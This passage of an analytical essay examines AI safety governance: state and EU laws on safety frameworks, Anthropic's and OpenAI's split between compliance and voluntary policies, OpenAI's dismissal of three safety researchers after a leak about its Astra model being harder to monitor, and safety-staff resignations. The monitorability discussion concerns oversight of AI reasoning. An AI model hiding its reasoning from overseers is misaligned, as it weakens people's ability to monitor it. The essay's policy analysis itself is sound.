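A company may change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore does not prevent a company from dropping a promise, but makes it harder to do so unnoticed.

New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

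The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it explains how a developer can meet binding duties under the AI Act. Signatories follow its rule on acceptable risk, write a safety framework, and report on their models to the European Commission's AI Office. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models...* (2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of global turnover.

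Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes, so a single fine in California or New York would barely affect it. But a fine of 3 percent of its revenue would be about $1 billion, based on Mowshowitz's figure of $35 billion for the year to September 2026.

### Why there are separate compliance documents

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, becoming the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said this framework would cover its legal duties, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it thought best practice should be. OpenAI made the same division in May 2026. Its Frontier Governance Framework applies parts of its approach to particular laws, while its Preparedness Framework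 remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond those laws.

An innocent reason for having two documents is that the laws cover some risks that a company's own policy may not. For example, Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which the company removed from its voluntary policy in February 2026.

The division may also let a company promise more in its voluntary policy without risking a fine for falling short. This is awkward for readers, because the most important conditions for pausing are in the document with less legal force.

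Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as models improved or competition grew. About two months later, it openly dropped its general pause commitment from the voluntary document.

Fear of enforcement doesn't explain most of the weakening, because it happened before California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Anthropic widened its exception for rivals in October 2024, and OpenAI added its own in April 2025. SB 53 better explains why companies now publish two documents than why either document contains escape clauses.

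### Two cases that should tell the explanations apart

Commercial incentives alone do not easily explain a company team that publishes its own negative results, or a nonprofit that does not say what would count as failure.

| Explanation | Company research team reports that its method failed | Nonprofit names no failure condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping is costly | likely, if no product depends on the method | unlikely, unless donors or recruits punish failure |
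| Research is easier to test | likely, where a simple comparison exists | likely only if its aims are hard to measure |
| Stopping alone doesn't reduce risk | no prediction | no prediction |
| Promises are enforceable | no prediction, because these laws don't cover research plans | unlikely, because no such law applies to it |

Google DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders fits the first two explanations equally well, because the company lost no sales by publishing it and the comparison was easy to make. A harder test is whether a company will admit problems with a method its products depend on. OpenAI did so when it acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The cost explanation doesn't easily account for this admission, which could have hurt sales, though OpenAI didn't give up on monitoring.

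The nonprofits are a bigger problem for all four explanations. The cost and enforcement explanations both suggest that nonprofits should make more precise commitments than companies. Testability can explain MIRI's imprecision, but not Redwood's. Competition for recruits may have mattered at Redwood, though the only evidence is Shlegeris's recollection.

A better explanation is that organisations write conditions when somebody asks for them. Companies had a template from METR, a common set of commitments from the Seoul summit, and later laws and graders. Nobody asked for the same from nonprofits or from the companies' own research teams, and both mostly left such conditions out of their plans. This explains who writes conditions but not how strong they are, which seems to depend more on what an organisation would lose by stopping and on how its rivals behave.

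### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outsiders often depend on employees to learn whether a company has met one of its own conditions. Companies that would lose a lot by stopping might discourage employees from being candid with outsiders. Critics saw an example of this in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it.

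The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, The Information had reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak, and its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, whom METR had hired to help read the records of the incident. They examined the three researchers' phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and the three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

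The three said they were given different reasons for their dismissal. Korbak was told, only orally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni was told he had talked too much with outside safety groups, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang was told she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

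OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations of its information policies, but it has not published the details. It said using Signal was against its rules but was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it strongly agreed with the requests in the researchers' letter: to keep outside auditors inside the company, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let safety staff talk openly with other researchers.

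Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this whether it fired the three researchers for dissent. They had pressed the company on monitoring and outside access and received no written explanation, which is reason for suspicion. However, they had been outspoken for some time without losing their jobs. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was glad to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did. Mowshowitz is sceptical of OpenAI but accepts it could have legal or ethical reasons for keeping the details private.

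The effect on other employees depends less on OpenAI's motive. Staff who don't know which conversation broke the rules have reason to avoid talking to outside groups at all, and Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to do so. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with those groups. This would take OpenAI little effort and would help even if the dismissals were justified.

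The dispute also shows how competition can unintentionally weaken a safety condition. A model's design is a valuable trade secret, but it can also determine whether people can read the model's reasoning. Anthropic faces the same conflict. It gave METR's staff much the same access as its own employees but excluded model architectures, because it thought that information was especially likely to leak.

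### The resignations

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he considered both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake. He thought that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. His first-hand account is close to the explanation that funding, products and reputation account for the differences.

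Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His statement is unusually frank and hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic silences its senior staff. It also shows that an admission can change very little if no condition is attached to it. Anthropic has never tied the public warning it planned in 2023 to any particular evidence.

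David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI bears more directly on safety frameworks, because he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier releases. In an essay of 3 October, he argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and fixing problems afterwards made periodic failures inevitable, and that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it does pause training and hold back models when it needs to slow down. Both statements can be true, because Robinson objected to a culture that expects to repair things later, and a few short pauses wouldn't refute that objection.

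People who resign in public are not a representative sample of employees, since contented employees rarely write about leaving. But the silence of those who stay isn't good evidence of contentment, because their salaries and shares depend on the company's success. A petition asking the US government to slow AI development may be a slightly better guide. Wang signed it with 1,385 others and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 percent of the employees of frontier companies. Even if she is right, the petition shows support for a slowdown that governments would impose on everyone, not necessarily for a company pausing alone.

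The one comparable case among the nonprofits is David Matolcsi's departure from ARC, which later publicised his criticism. It was easier for ARC to be generous than for OpenAI, because ARC has no product whose secrets a rival could copy.
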